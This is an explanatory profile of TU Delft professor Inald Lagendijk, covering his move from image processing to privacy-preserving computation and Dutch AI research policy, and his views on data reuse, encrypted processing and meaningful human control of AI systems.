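# Inald Lagendijk's public views on AI, privacy and digital society in the Netherlands

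## Who is Inald Lagendijk, and where has he spoken about AI?

Inald Lagendijk (born 1962) is a Dutch computer scientist and Distinguished Professor in Computing-based Society at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He became known for his work in image processing, later worked on methods for protecting data, and from about 2010 spent increasing time on Dutch research policy on data and artificial intelligence (AI). His public remarks on AI concern privacy, human control over automated systems, and what government and citizens should do about both. He has made few such remarks, and most appeared in publications of his university or the Dutch research community. The physicist Ad Lagendijk, who has written newspaper columns, is a different person.

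### From blurred photographs to neural networks

Lagendijk studied electrical engineering at TU Delft in the 1980s, before computer science was a separate course of study. In IPN's *Coaching connector*, a career interview dated 15 September 2025, he recalls an early fascination with information theory, the mathematical study of how much information a message carries and how to send it reliably. A message that had probability p of arriving carries −log₂ p bits, so a fully predictable message carries none, and the predictable part of a signal need not be sent. Lagendijk remembers being drawn to the underlying questions of what data, information and knowledge are, and thinks AI has made them more relevant than ever.

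His 1990 doctoral thesis was about recovering information from distorted images. A camera that moves or is out of focus blurs each point of a scene into its neighbours, and noise distorts the image further. Iterative restoration, the technique in the thesis title, starts with a guess at the sharp picture. The computer blurs the guess, compares the result with the real photograph, uses the difference to correct the guess, and repeats. Each round also amplifies the noise, so the method needs either a rule for stopping or an assumption about what real pictures look like.

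Lagendijk next worked on compression, where the problem, as he puts it in the interview, is what information to preserve when an image becomes a .jpg file. JPEG software divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones only roughly or drops them, because the eye hardly misses them. Lagendijk says that he worked out theoretical descriptions of information and then turned them into algorithms, the steps a computer follows to turn data into a result. Here the result is a smaller file, while in the debates he joined later it is more often a score or a decision about a person. He adds that some of the resulting compression techniques are now so common that he and his colleagues no longer teach them.

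Lagendijk says he came to security because anybody could copy films and music once they fitted on a disc. He worked first on watermarking, which hides a mark in an image or film so that its owner can recognise a copy, and then on cryptography and privacy, as the question became which information is essential to protect. The short list of key publications on his TU Delft staff page, *Prof.dr.ir. R.L. (Inald) Lagendijk*, follows the same order: image deblurring (1990), watermarking (2000), video content protection (2005), face recognition that preserves privacy (2009) and signal processing on encrypted data (2013). Between 2005 and 2009, the focus shifts from protecting the owner of a film to protecting the person in a picture, whose face a computer can match without decrypting the picture.

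That brought him to personal data, meaning information that someone can link to an identifiable person, which covers much more than names and addresses. *What Artificial Intelligence (AI) means to your privacy*, an article in TU Delft's news magazine Delta with several comments by Lagendijk, gives as examples of data website clicks, the number of steps a person takes in a day, Amazon orders, favourite tracks on Spotify and the contents of a medical record. A step count becomes personal data when it is stored under a user's account, for example. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in Dutch the AVG) has governed such information across the European Union. An organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, must collect them for a stated purpose and may take no more than that purpose requires, and people have a right to see what it holds about them. Lagendijk's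 interest in privacy as an engineering problem predates the GDPR, since his face-recognition paper appeared nine years before the regulation took effect.

In the 2025 interview, he extends the question of what is essential to AI. "In contemporary AI, a neural network compresses vast amounts of data," he tells IPN, and then asks how the selection works. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers run examples through the network, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and have the computer adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Afterwards they can set the examples aside and keep only the numbers, which for a large modern network usually take up far less space than the text or images used to train it. Training is a kind of compression in the sense that the network cannot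 retain everything, and what it does retain is roughly whatever helped reduce the error.

The comparison with JPEG is limited. A JPEG file reproduces one particular picture, and the format's designers decided in advance what to discard. Nobody writes such a rule for a neural network, where the selection emerges from training and is spread across the network's numbers. An engineer who wants to know what the network kept, and why, has to examine it after training. This may be why Lagendijk asks "But how does that work exactly?" without answering the question.

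Lagendijk doesn't call any of this a theory, and it would be a mistake to treat it as one. He is looking back at the age of 62 or 63 and finding that his projects are connected. The meaning of "essential" also changes between them. The scene in front of the camera determines what is essential in a blurred photograph, and the viewer's eye determines it in a compressed one. In a medical record, it is largely the information that could hurt the patient if it got out. He doesn't say who or what should determine it for a neural network.

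### A deliberate move into policy

Lagendijk says his move from research to policy was a conscious decision. He became an assistant professor before finishing his doctorate and a full professor by 37, which fits the Antoni van Leeuwenhoek professorship that TU Delft awarded him in 1999. After ten years of research as a professor, he says, you start looking for new challenges, and he asked himself where he could make a difference. He had already supervised many students (more than 40 completed doctoral theses, by TU Delft's count) and published his share of papers, and he thought many talented younger people could do that work as well as he could, or better. He had found through committees and steering groups that he was good at drawing up strategic agendas and getting people to start something together.

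His list of posts suggests that the change was slower than it is in the story. By 2004 he was chairing the board of Freeband, a national research programme on communication technology, and from 2008 he sat on the advisory council of the national ICT research authority. He also kept publishing. In 2024 he co-authored a paper on how companies in a supply chain can share the routes of goods while keeping the routes hidden, the kind of privacy problem he had worked on for fifteen years.

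Lagendijk's most visible policy post, and the longest of those relevant here, was captain of science in the national "top team" for ICT, from May 2015 to December 2024. Top sectors are fields of the economy in which the Dutch government plans research and innovation jointly with companies and universities. Lagendijk tells IPN that computer science had long felt like a neglected child beside physics and chemistry, and that having a top sector with its own budget did much for the field's confidence. As proof of its progress, he points out that two of the ten key technologies in the government's National Technology Strategy are plainly computer science subjects. His arguments for more spending on AI research may be right, but he makes them as a representative of the people who would do the research, not as a disinterested observer.

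Several other posts gave him a platform on AI in particular. He founded Commit2Data, a public-private research programme on big data, and coordinated it between 2014 and 2016. From 2018 to 2021 he was scientific director of AiTech, the TU Delft programme on human control of automated systems. In 2019 he chaired the group that wrote AIREA-NL, the first national research agenda for AI, and in 2020 and 2021 he was on the strategy team of the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), a partnership of government, business and research bodies. By then the description of his research had changed. ECP's speaker biography, *prof.dr.ir. Inald Lagendijk*, lists his current subjects as privacy protection, data sharing, the transparency of algorithms and human control. It must date from around 2020 because it includes his place on that strategy team. It also lists more than 30 years' experience in digital signal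 processing, the wider field that includes his work on images, but does not mention images.

Teaching kept him at the university when industry made offers. "I am a natural teacher, a compulsive explainer," he says. (The introduction to the interview has "compulsory", evidently a slip.) To teach better, he once took a week-long theatre course in Maastricht, where the teachers were blunt about his posture and the faces he pulled without knowing it. In 2025 he expected to retire in a couple of years. He hopes to keep coaching young researchers after that, but does not want to become the "know-it-all grandpa in the attic". When people ask him to join a project, he first warns them that he will not just nod along but will give his honest opinion, which they are free to ignore.

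The interview is sympathetic, and Lagendijk has ties to its publisher, ICT Research Platform Nederland (IPN), an umbrella body for Dutch computer science. According to its *I/O Magazine* (2025), IPN's members include the research school ASCI, the technical universities' joint institute NIRICT and the foundation COMMIT. Lagendijk sat on ASCI's management team, directed NIRICT for six years and joined COMMIT's board in 2011. He was talking to colleagues about a shared history, and nobody pressed him on a hard case. The interview is good evidence of how he sees his career, but on AI it offers little beyond the passage about compression and his part in founding the national AI bodies.

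### Lectures, interviews and policy papers

The earliest item in the public record is a lecture, "Get Real! Reflections on Trustworthy Virtuality", which Lagendijk gave on 11 January 2008 at the ceremony for the university's anniversary. TU Delft's *166th Dies Natalis* (2008) lists it in the day's programme, after a talk on the university of the future by Charles Vest, a former president of MIT, but includes no text or abstract of the lecture. Judging by its title, the lecture may have been about when people can trust what they meet in digital form, a natural subject for a specialist in watermarking. That is a guess, and it would be rash to trace any of his later views back to the lecture.

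For some years after that, his name appears mainly on documents he wrote with others. Team ICT's *COMMIT2DATA* (2015), the white paper that proposed the big-data programme, names a team of six. Lagendijk is the only one listed with a university; the others include people from the electronics company Thales, an employers' organisation and the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Some 40 scientists contributed to the research agenda AIREA-NL. TU Delft credits him with "strategic contributions" to the papers that led to the NL AIC, without indicating which passages are his. A 2022 article on how to build human control into AI systems lists him last of thirteen authors. These documents show what groups that included Lagendijk agreed on, so any given sentence may not reflect his own wording or view.

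The Dutch National Research Agenda is a public programme that sorts research questions into "routes". From 2016 to 2021, Lagendijk was the figurehead of the route on responsible access to big data and its use. After his term ended, Goené, van den Ende and van Leeuwen (2023) reviewed the route's questions in *Op zoek naar een nieuwe maatschappelijke agenda rondom Big Data en AI*, in light of how much the field had changed since 2015. Their review shows what the route covered, from traffic jams to the efficiency of health care, but the judgements in it are theirs, not his. TU Delft also lists some short films related to the route: clips about data-handling principles from a project he led between 2018 and 2021, an interview with him about trust in big data, and *Robin*, a film that presents viewers with dilemmas such as whether to let big data determine their ideal career.

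Most of Lagendijk's quoted remarks on AI come from a few years around 2020. The only interview by a journalist outside the university and the research organisations is *When it comes to AI, it's all or nothing* (te Roller, 2019), which ran in Research Professional News, a trade publication on research policy, apparently in April. It reports his call for more AI funding immediately if the Netherlands was to lead in the field. The Delta article on privacy is undated, but its writer, Davide Zanon, was a trainee editor who had begun a one-year master's course in September 2018, which points to 2018 or 2019. TU Delft's *Smart systems provide support and also protect against prejudices*, a feature on AI in justice and security, is also undated, but his membership of the NL AIC strategy team suggests 2020 or 2021. All three pieces predate the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. His remarks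 on AI in them refer to systems that sort, score and recommend, not to chatbots or the AI agents of 2026.

Almost no public statements by Lagendijk turn up outside these circles. Web searches covering national newspapers, Dutch radio and the Dutch ICT trade press found no interviews with him or opinion pieces by him, although newspaper archives may hold something that these searches missed. The only two entries in the media section of his staff page are a 2009 item about three new ways to steal the secrets on a laptop and a November 2023 university news item about four Delft researchers who became fellows of the Netherlands Academy of Engineering.

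## What does he say about privacy and the use of personal data?

Lagendijk's plainest public remarks on privacy are a few sentences in an article Davide Zanon wrote for Delta after the Google Home affair. The article almost certainly dates from the summer of 2019. The Flemish broadcaster VRT reported in July 2019 that Google contractors were listening to recordings from people's smart speakers, and Zanon treats the affair as fresh news. He also mentions a recent post in which Mark Zuckerberg said the future is private, which fits Zuckerberg's announcements that spring.

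### Limits on reuse, and a warning about overprotection

Lagendijk asks who owns the data and what AI can do for us "in our context". He says that engineers develop AI to learn from data in a specific setting, and that developers must attach rules to it so that nobody uses the gathered data for other purposes. But he also warns that "overprotecting access to data" could make AI "dumb" or hamper research. He says people who experiment with AI learn by trial and error and need room to make mistakes.

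In the article, Juan Manuel Durán, an assistant professor at TU Delft, says that AI could be "harmless or immensely harmful" and that biased thinking leads to biased algorithms. The statement that AI will always be biased is Zanon's own. Lagendijk does not mention bias in any of his quotes.

His two demands are compatible if access to data is treated separately from the purpose it is used for. For example, a hospital could let a research team see the full records of ten thousand heart patients but use them only to predict heart failure. The team would have rich data without any of it going to an insurer. Lagendijk doesn't say this explicitly, but the most natural reading of his quotes is that he wants generous access to data for an agreed purpose and no other use of it.

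A strict rule against reusing data becomes a problem when the research is itself the new use. Doctors wrote those records to treat patients, so the rule would stop researchers from training a neural network on them, and the researchers would call that overprotection. The GDPR eases the conflict by treating scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. Lagendijk mentions no such exception in Delta, and he doesn't say who should decide when a new use goes too far. The room for mistakes also needs a limit, because leaking patient records, unlike training a bad model, can't be undone.

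It is also unclear whether the rules apply to the AI system or the data. The "it" to which developers must attach them seems to be the AI system, but the rules are meant to restrict the data. The SNOWDROP project in his Commit2Data programme illustrates the difference. According to *C2D*, the programme's 2024 retrospective magazine, researchers built a model that uses patients' medical information to predict who will fall because of their medicines. Some of the project's algorithms now help to find people at greater risk of lung cancer. Patients may well welcome that, but it is a new purpose, and a rule that covered only the original data might not apply to an algorithm reused for another task.

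It is hard to say who owns data, because European law gives people rights over their data without making anyone its owner in the way a person owns a physical object. The question had already come up in Lagendijk's circle when Team ICT, in the Commit2Data white paper, called questions about the ownership and destruction of information "largely unanswered" wherever copies circulate freely.

The Delta article is poor evidence of what Lagendijk thinks of large technology companies. Zanon, not Lagendijk, calls the affair another misbehaviour by a "tech giant". Lagendijk addresses developers in general, names no company, and neither criticises nor defends Google. His question about ownership does apply to a firm that keeps recordings from living rooms, and a ban on reuse would seriously affect such a firm.

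### Computing on data that stay hidden

By 2019, Lagendijk had worked for a decade on encrypted processing, which lets the company that runs a server do calculations on data without being able to read it. This makes the choice between access to data and protection of it less stark. *Encrypted signal processing for privacy protection* (Lagendijk, Erkin and Barni, 2013) introduced the technique to engineers who work with images, sound and other signals. The three researchers were concerned that face recognition and personalised recommendations rely on sensitive information, which others can abuse if it is processed on a remote server. The article covers two methods, secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption.

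A small example, not from the article, illustrates multiparty computation. Hospitals A, B and C want to know how many patients they have in total with a rare disease, without revealing their own figures. A has 12, B has 7 and C has 20. They agree to calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any result. Each hospital splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure modulo 100. Hospital A might draw 35 and 48. It then needs 29, because 35 + 48 + 29 = 112, which leaves 12. Each hospital keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

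| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 35 | 48 | 29 | 12 |
| Hospital B | 61 | 90 | 56 | 7 |
| Hospital C | 14 | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| Total modulo 100 | 10 | 11 | 18 | 39 |

Each hospital now adds up the shares it holds, which form one column of the table, and announces the result. The results are 10, 11 and 18, which add up to 39, the correct total. Hospital A has seen the share 61 from B but can infer nothing from it, because B's other two shares could bring the sum to any number from 0 to 99. A can work out from the announcements that B and C have 27 cases together, but it could also do so from the total alone, by subtracting its own 12 from 39. The modulus must be larger than any possible total, because a total of 139 would also have come out as 39.

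Homomorphic encryption allows a single outside server to compute on data it cannot read. In the Paillier system, a user encrypts a number a as gᵃrⁿ modulo n², where g and n are public and r is a fresh random number. If the server multiplies this by gᵇsⁿ, an encryption of b, it gets gᵃ⁺ᵇ(rs)ⁿ, which is a valid encryption of a + b. Raising an encryption to the power k multiplies the hidden number by k in the same way. Only the holder of the private key can decrypt the result. Paillier has no direct way to multiply two hidden numbers together or compare them, so the server needs the key holder's help for those steps.

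*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition* (2009), which Lagendijk wrote with Erkin, Guajardo and three others, describes a way to recognise faces in encrypted pictures. In its scenario, an airport has a traveller's photograph and the police have a list of faces. The airport should learn whether the traveller is on the list, and the police should learn nothing about who is travelling. The airport's computer encrypts each pixel and sends the picture to the police computer, which reduces it, still encrypted, to twelve numbers that describe the face. The police computer then compares these with the twelve numbers for each face on the list to find the closest match. When it needs the airport's computer to help with the calculation, it first disguises the intermediate values with random numbers so that the airport learns nothing from them. Only the airport can decrypt the final answer.

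The researchers tested the system on small portraits of 40 people, with eight pictures of each person on the list (320 in all) and two more used as queries. The system named the right person about 96% of the time, as often as the same method without encryption. A query took about 40 seconds on an ordinary workstation, or 18 if the computers had prepared some of the random numbers in advance. Everyone in the test was on the list, so the 96% does not measure how often the system would wrongly flag a stranger, which matters a great deal at an airport. Each extra face added about 0.054 seconds, so searching a list of a million would have taken some 15 hours per traveller. Later that year, *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition* (Sadeghi, Schneider and Wehrenberg, 2009) reported a faster version that searched 1,000 faces in under 13 seconds.

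These speeds are out of date. The 2009 experiment used 1,024-bit keys, which are too short by current standards, and face recognition now uses neural networks, which need far more calculation than comparing twelve numbers. Encrypted processing has meanwhile reached ordinary products. Since 2024, Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones, for instance to look up a caller's number without the database operator learning it. *PETs in praktijk*, a guide to privacy techniques from the Dutch consultancy Highberg, presents multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption as two of several options, which an organisation weighs by purpose, by where its data are and by budget. In 2025 and 2026, encrypted processing still suits short, well-defined calculations best, because it takes much more computation than working with readable data.

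### Who may ask which question?

Encrypted processing hides the inputs, but somebody still has to decide which calculations to allow. Lagendijk doesn't make this point in Delta, but it follows from the hospital example. Suppose the hospitals repeat the calculation the next day without C and get 19. Anyone who has seen both totals can work out that C has 20 cases, even though every hospital followed the procedure and the encryption worked. The hospitals would have to agree beforehand which totals to calculate, for which groups and how often, and somebody would need the power to refuse requests.

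Differential privacy is a partial technical remedy. It adds random noise to results so that no single person's data can change them much. TU Delft lists two papers on its uses, from 2022 and 2024, that Lagendijk co-authored. Someone must still choose how much accuracy to give up, and the noise doesn't help distinguish good questions from bad ones.

Encryption alone does not satisfy the law either. An organisation must keep to the stated purpose even if it processes the data in a privacy-friendly way, according to a white paper from the University of Groningen. Encrypted processing can support the rule Lagendijk wants only if people first agree on the purpose and the software blocks every calculation outside it. It also hinders the trial and error he wants to protect. A researcher training a model usually looks at the odd cases, corrects mislabelled records and tries again, which is hard when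 nobody can read the data.

At the airport, the police don't learn who passes through, but the system still compares every traveller's face with a police list that somebody has drawn up. Erkin and Guajardo offer the technique for situations where face recognition is "beneficial for society but too privacy intrusive". It is just as reasonable to worry that officials may scan crowds they would otherwise have left alone if the privacy objection loses its force. The researchers recognise that cryptography is not enough and call for "a careful policy" on who gets to see biometric data. That sentence, which Lagendijk wrote with five others, is the closest he comes to addressing the problem here. They also assume that both sides follow the protocol, but a police force could do so while secretly adding journalists to its list.

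### Data as a "natural" resource

Team ICT, of which Lagendijk was a member, took a more commercial view in its 2015 white paper, describing big data as the 21st century's "natural" resource for innovation. The comparison suits power-grid readings better than medical records, because extracting a natural resource such as coal doesn't put anyone's privacy at risk.

In the plan, the team asks how to protect individuals' privacy and companies' trade secrets while still letting analysts do their work, which is close to the balance Lagendijk sought in Delta four years later. The team wants better ways to make data anonymous or encrypt them, and complains of the "undesirable overhead" of cryptography. A face search that takes 40 seconds is an example of that overhead. For health research, the team recommends an approach in which "compute visits the data". Each hospital keeps its records, runs the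 researchers' program on them and returns only the results.

Elsewhere in the white paper, the team asks how people can use data collected for one purpose for "a completely different application", and treats this as an engineering problem to solve. That sounds like the reverse of Lagendijk's 2019 demand in Delta that developers prevent such reuse. However, the passage is mainly about making data understandable to other computer systems, and it covers factories and power grids as well as people. It also doesn't show that he changed his mind, because the group wrote the text and nothing marks this passage as his.

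Team ICT had asked for €154 million over five years for the programme, but the final budget was €62 million, including €17 million from private parties, according to Commit2Data. The programme funded more than 60 projects. Boudewijn Haverkort, who chaired it, recalls that sectors differed widely in how far they were allowed to share data. His colleague Aldert de Jongste says they had hoped that scientific themes common to all sectors would hold the programme together, but that they did not. Data privacy and security was one of those themes in the 2015 plan.

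The videos from VWData, the big-data project that Lagendijk led until 2021, introduce two sets of principles with confusingly similar names. FAIR is about data, which should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable together with other data) and reusable. Team ICT had already recommended these principles in 2015. FACT is about the work of data scientists and stands for fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency. The FAIR principles don't require data to be fair in the ordinary sense, or public. For example, a hospital can publish a precise description of a dataset and the conditions for using it, while keeping the records themselves private.

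The two sets fit Lagendijk's wish for both access and restraint, but they leave open what to do when reuse and confidentiality conflict, for instance when a company asks to train a commercial product on that hospital's records. He may have discussed such a case in his interview about trust in big data, but no transcript has been found.

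## How does he think people can keep control of AI systems?

Lagendijk wants engineers to build human control into AI systems as they design them. He says in *Human control of artificial intelligence*, an undated interview for TU Delft's magazine Delft Outlook, that this is because institutes issue codes of behaviour along the lines of "thou shalt", but "little attention is given ...". The interview probably took place in the summer or autumn of 2018, since TU Delft was still recruiting the researchers it mentions, and its job advertisement, *Postdoctoral researcher on meaningful human control of autonomous intelligent systems* (2018), gave 26 August as the deadline.

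The complaint followed a tour of the campus. The rector had asked Lagendijk and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of the ethics of information technology, what Delft could contribute to a national research programme on the digital society. They found AI in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. The researchers they met were enthusiastic, but when pressed, most weren't entirely sure how the AI worked or what an input error would do.

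### Four or five examples

TU Delft's response was AiTech, with a budget of €2 million, half from the university's executive board and half from the faculties. The money paid for eight postdocs from four faculties (computer science, policy and management, industrial design, and mechanical engineering) to work for two years, each splitting their time between two faculties. Applicants had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control, define and quantify control in the case at hand, and lead to a technical application.

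Lagendijk said he would be delighted with "four or five examples" in which the team had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems. He added that the university's task was "not just to issue warnings" but to develop solutions.

AiTech got the number of projects he hoped for. According to TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*, five were under way in September 2019, and the symposium's talks dealt with uncertainty, trust, predictability and human rights. Systems with control built in are harder to find in the AiTech news that TU Delft published between 2019 and 2022, which is mostly about papers and events. The closest to a product is an industrial design student's master's project, a job-search platform that lets people explore vacancies by task. It may well produce better matches, but it doesn't show how people keep control of an AI system.

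Some of the postdocs may have built prototypes that the news page leaves out. AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) credits AiTech and related projects with influential research, a community of researchers and an effect on Dutch and EU policy documents. That is a real achievement, but Lagendijk had complained that there was too little engineering.

### Tracking and tracing

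In the summer of 2019 Lagendijk told Delta that people must have "a clear idea of [an AI system's] functioning principles" and be able to intervene if needed. Meaningful human control, the concept behind AiTech, includes both demands and adds others. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 promoted the term from 2013. Campaigners worried that a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals him to would count as being in control, even if he understands nothing of what he is doing.

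In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the slogan "meaningful human control" into two conditions. They drew on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Recognising a reason is different from being able to act on it. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so they apply the same conditions to it.

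Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, including when circumstances change. For example, the system would have to register whether there were children near a military target, and the attack would have to stop if there were. In a well-known example of a tracking failure, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, and a high score on the original photographs could not reveal this.

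TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* gives the example of an Uber ride whose price soars because people are fleeing a terrorist attack. The pricing software tracks demand well but doesn't track the reason for it, which is what matters morally.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That person doesn't have to be at the controls when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand whether the plane's collision-avoidance system will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If the designers made that check impossible, responsibility moves back to them.

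Neither condition specifies whose reasons count. The reasons may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's, and people who agree on the theory can still disagree on whether a given system satisfies it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose.

### One rejected applicant

Engineers can't do much with a requirement that software "respond to moral reasons", so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a design team could work on. Lagendijk co-authored the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2022. The group developed the properties by brainstorming across disciplines and sorting the ideas into themes, so the case for them rests on argument rather than experiment.

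One of the paper's two cases is a hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions on video. Software uses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to score them on traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It was trained on interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software draws up the list for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money and hopes for a more diverse workforce.

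Suppose that the software rejects an applicant who stammers, because it has treated her pauses as a sign of low conscientiousness. (The stammer is an addition to the paper's case.)

The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify where a system ought to operate, and to keep it within those limits. For hiring, they name the employer's interest in reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how they present themselves. A team that had written down these interests would have had to ask whether to score voices at all. It might have decided not to, and the researchers explicitly allow that AI may be unacceptable in a given setting.

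The people and the AI must also have compatible representations of the task. The recruiter uses "conscientious" to mean someone who finishes work on time, but the software has only a statistical link between how current employees speak and the marks their managers gave them. If few of those employees stammer, the software has learned almost nothing about people who do. Data on current employees is also an odd choice for a company that wants to hire people unlike them.

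Third, people need the ability and authority to act on their responsibility, so nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The recruiter has the authority to overrule the list. But if she signs it without watching the video or seeing how the score came about, she lacks the ability, and it would be unfair to make her the scapegoat. The applicant has even less control, because she gets no feedback that would let her correct the mistake.

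The fourth property is a link between what the AI does and decisions by people who know they are morally responsible. Whoever chose the training videos or set the pass mark should have known at the time that this was a moral decision, and anyone investigating the rejection should be able to find those decisions. This requires records, because without them the supplier can blame the employer's pass mark and the employer can blame the supplier's software.

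Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree.

### From a value to a requirement

Lagendijk told TU Delft, for its feature on justice and security, that researchers are discovering "slowly but surely" how to build legal, ethical and social aspects into technology. His examples include "human control by design". He describes Delft's approach in terms similar to Design for Values, the method for turning values such as autonomy into something a programmer can build. Its advocates want values to shape a technology while it is still easy to change, rather than be debated once it is in use.

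Among other tools, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend a three-level value hierarchy. For the hiring system, the top level could be the applicant's autonomy over how she presents herself. The middle level defines what this means in the setting, for example that she can see and challenge what the software has inferred about her. The bottom level consists of design requirements, such as that the software must show her the score and the behaviour behind it, let her reply, and block a rejection until a recruiter has opened the reply. A tester can check whether the block works, but could not test a requirement as general as "respect autonomy".

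Each step down the hierarchy involves a judgement, though. An employer could decide that a line in an email inviting questions is enough and draw a tidy hierarchy to justify it, but an applicant who stammers would probably object. The hierarchy makes the choice visible but doesn't ensure that it is a good one, which is a reason to involve the people affected, as Evgeni Aizenberg and van den Hoven proposed in AiTech's 2020 paper on human rights.

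### Measuring control, and having time to use it

AiTech asked its researchers to quantify human control, which critics of the concept doubt is possible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly concede the point in their 2022 paper. They say that more of each property means more control, but that deciding how much is enough takes a "qualitative and situated analysis". They leave the choice of metrics to each application. In 2024, Abbink, Amoroso and four colleagues still called the precise meaning of the concept an open question in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*. Three of the six had worked on the 2022 paper.

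Research on automated driving has come closest to measuring meaningful human control numerically. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes a model, from earlier work with colleagues, that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert such control. The score covers tracing but not whether the car responds to the right reasons, which is harder to assess. Calvert finds that such methods are too specific to one field and that interpretations of the concept have diverged, and proposes common principles and a general framework. These are based on a literature review and expert advice, so they organise the problem of measurement but don't solve it.

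The other main objection is that the person formally in charge may be unable to control the system. Abbink and colleagues point out that a driver may have too little time to react when the automation disengages, and some systems process more data than anyone can monitor. AI agents have made this worse by 2026, because they can take hundreds of steps between human checks.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept the objection and build it into their third property, since authority without ability doesn't count as control. Designers can warn the driver earlier, train her better or have the car fall back to a safe state. They can also use shared control, in which driver and car steer together the whole time, so that she stays engaged in driving. If she still can't intervene, she shouldn't be held responsible.

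Calvert argues that control doesn't have to come from the driver. Designers, regulators and society at large also influence what a car does, less directly but with months to think instead of seconds. His point about time is convincing, but his approach spreads responsibility over many people. Delta, which also ran the 2018 interview, described a self-driving car that brakes hard for a bump in the road and is hit from behind. The road builder, the carmaker, the software developer and the second driver could all be to blame. The engineer Mary Cummings prefers certification because people make mistakes with automation. Calvert replies that even the official who certifies a system is part of human control. By that broad definition, almost any regulated product is under some human control, so a lot depends on what counts as "meaningful" control.

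Lack of knowledge is harder to fix than lack of time. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), people must understand how a system makes decisions, and if they can prove that they met reasonable duties of control, there is a clear basis for deciding who is accountable. But nobody can yet fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular answer. The 2018 version of tracing is more realistic because it requires an understanding of what the system can do and what effects it may have, much of which a company can learn by testing.

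Abbink and colleagues also warn against assuming that more human control is always better. They give the example of drunk driving, a problem that self-driving cars don't have.

### When the system should hand over

To make use of people's limited time, Lagendijk wants AI systems to detect when a task lies outside their domain and pass the decision to a responsible person, Wassink reports in *AI system should know its own limits*. Lagendijk said that this ability did not exist yet. In the same lecture, to the Bataafsch Society, he said that every AI system makes mistakes, which may be amusing when it sorts apples from pears but much less so when it selects job candidates. The report is undated but mentions the NL AIC, so he gave the lecture in late 2019 at the earliest.

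The idea fits his 2019 remark in Delta that AI is "bad at dealing with data outside its parameters". By parameters he evidently means the range of data a system has learned from, not the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The remark is out of date as a statement about AI in general, because the general-purpose models of 2026 have learned from such broad material that far less lies outside it, and they handle many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. It remains a fair description of narrow systems like the hiring software. General-purpose models still fail on some unusual cases, often in fluent prose that gives the user no warning.

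The limit is hard to detect. If a program can only label pictures as wolf or husky, its scores for the two add up to 100% whatever the picture shows. Its designers can have it refer a picture to a person when neither score reaches 90%, but a photograph of a cat may still score 95% for wolf. Developers now have better methods, and chatbots can express doubt or ask for help, but none of this is reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

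Someone must also be available to take over. If the hiring system referred one in ten of 2,000 applicants to a recruiter, she would have 200 videos to watch, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each. An employer who bought the software to save on screening staff may give her much less time than that.

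## What has he asked of the Dutch government and public?

Lagendijk has mainly asked the government for money. In the spring of 2019 he called for immediate extra AI funding. Te Roller wrote in the introduction to the interview that the Netherlands had good digital infrastructure and plenty of expertise in data science, but that the UK, France and Germany were investing billions of euros.

By November Lagendijk thought the Netherlands was already late. "It isn't five to twelve, it is five past twelve," he says in *The Netherlands is losing ground in artificial intelligence*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology. He says the quality of Dutch research was still very high, but other countries were speeding up, and the US, China, Germany and Sweden offered researchers much better terms. He considers the Netherlands good at machine learning and at teaching ethics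 to machines. A self-driving car can learn the rules of the road, but other norms and values are harder to teach.

The article also cites the consultancy Oxford Insights, which had ranked the Netherlands fifth, and then fourteenth, in its index of how ready governments are to use AI. This is weak evidence of decline, because the first edition covered only the OECD countries and the second nearly the whole world. Carlo van de Weijer, who directed Eindhoven's AI institute and worked with Lagendijk in the NL AIC, also gave the ranking little weight. He agreed that substantial investment was urgent, but thought it was "definitely not too late" and that researchers care about more than pay.

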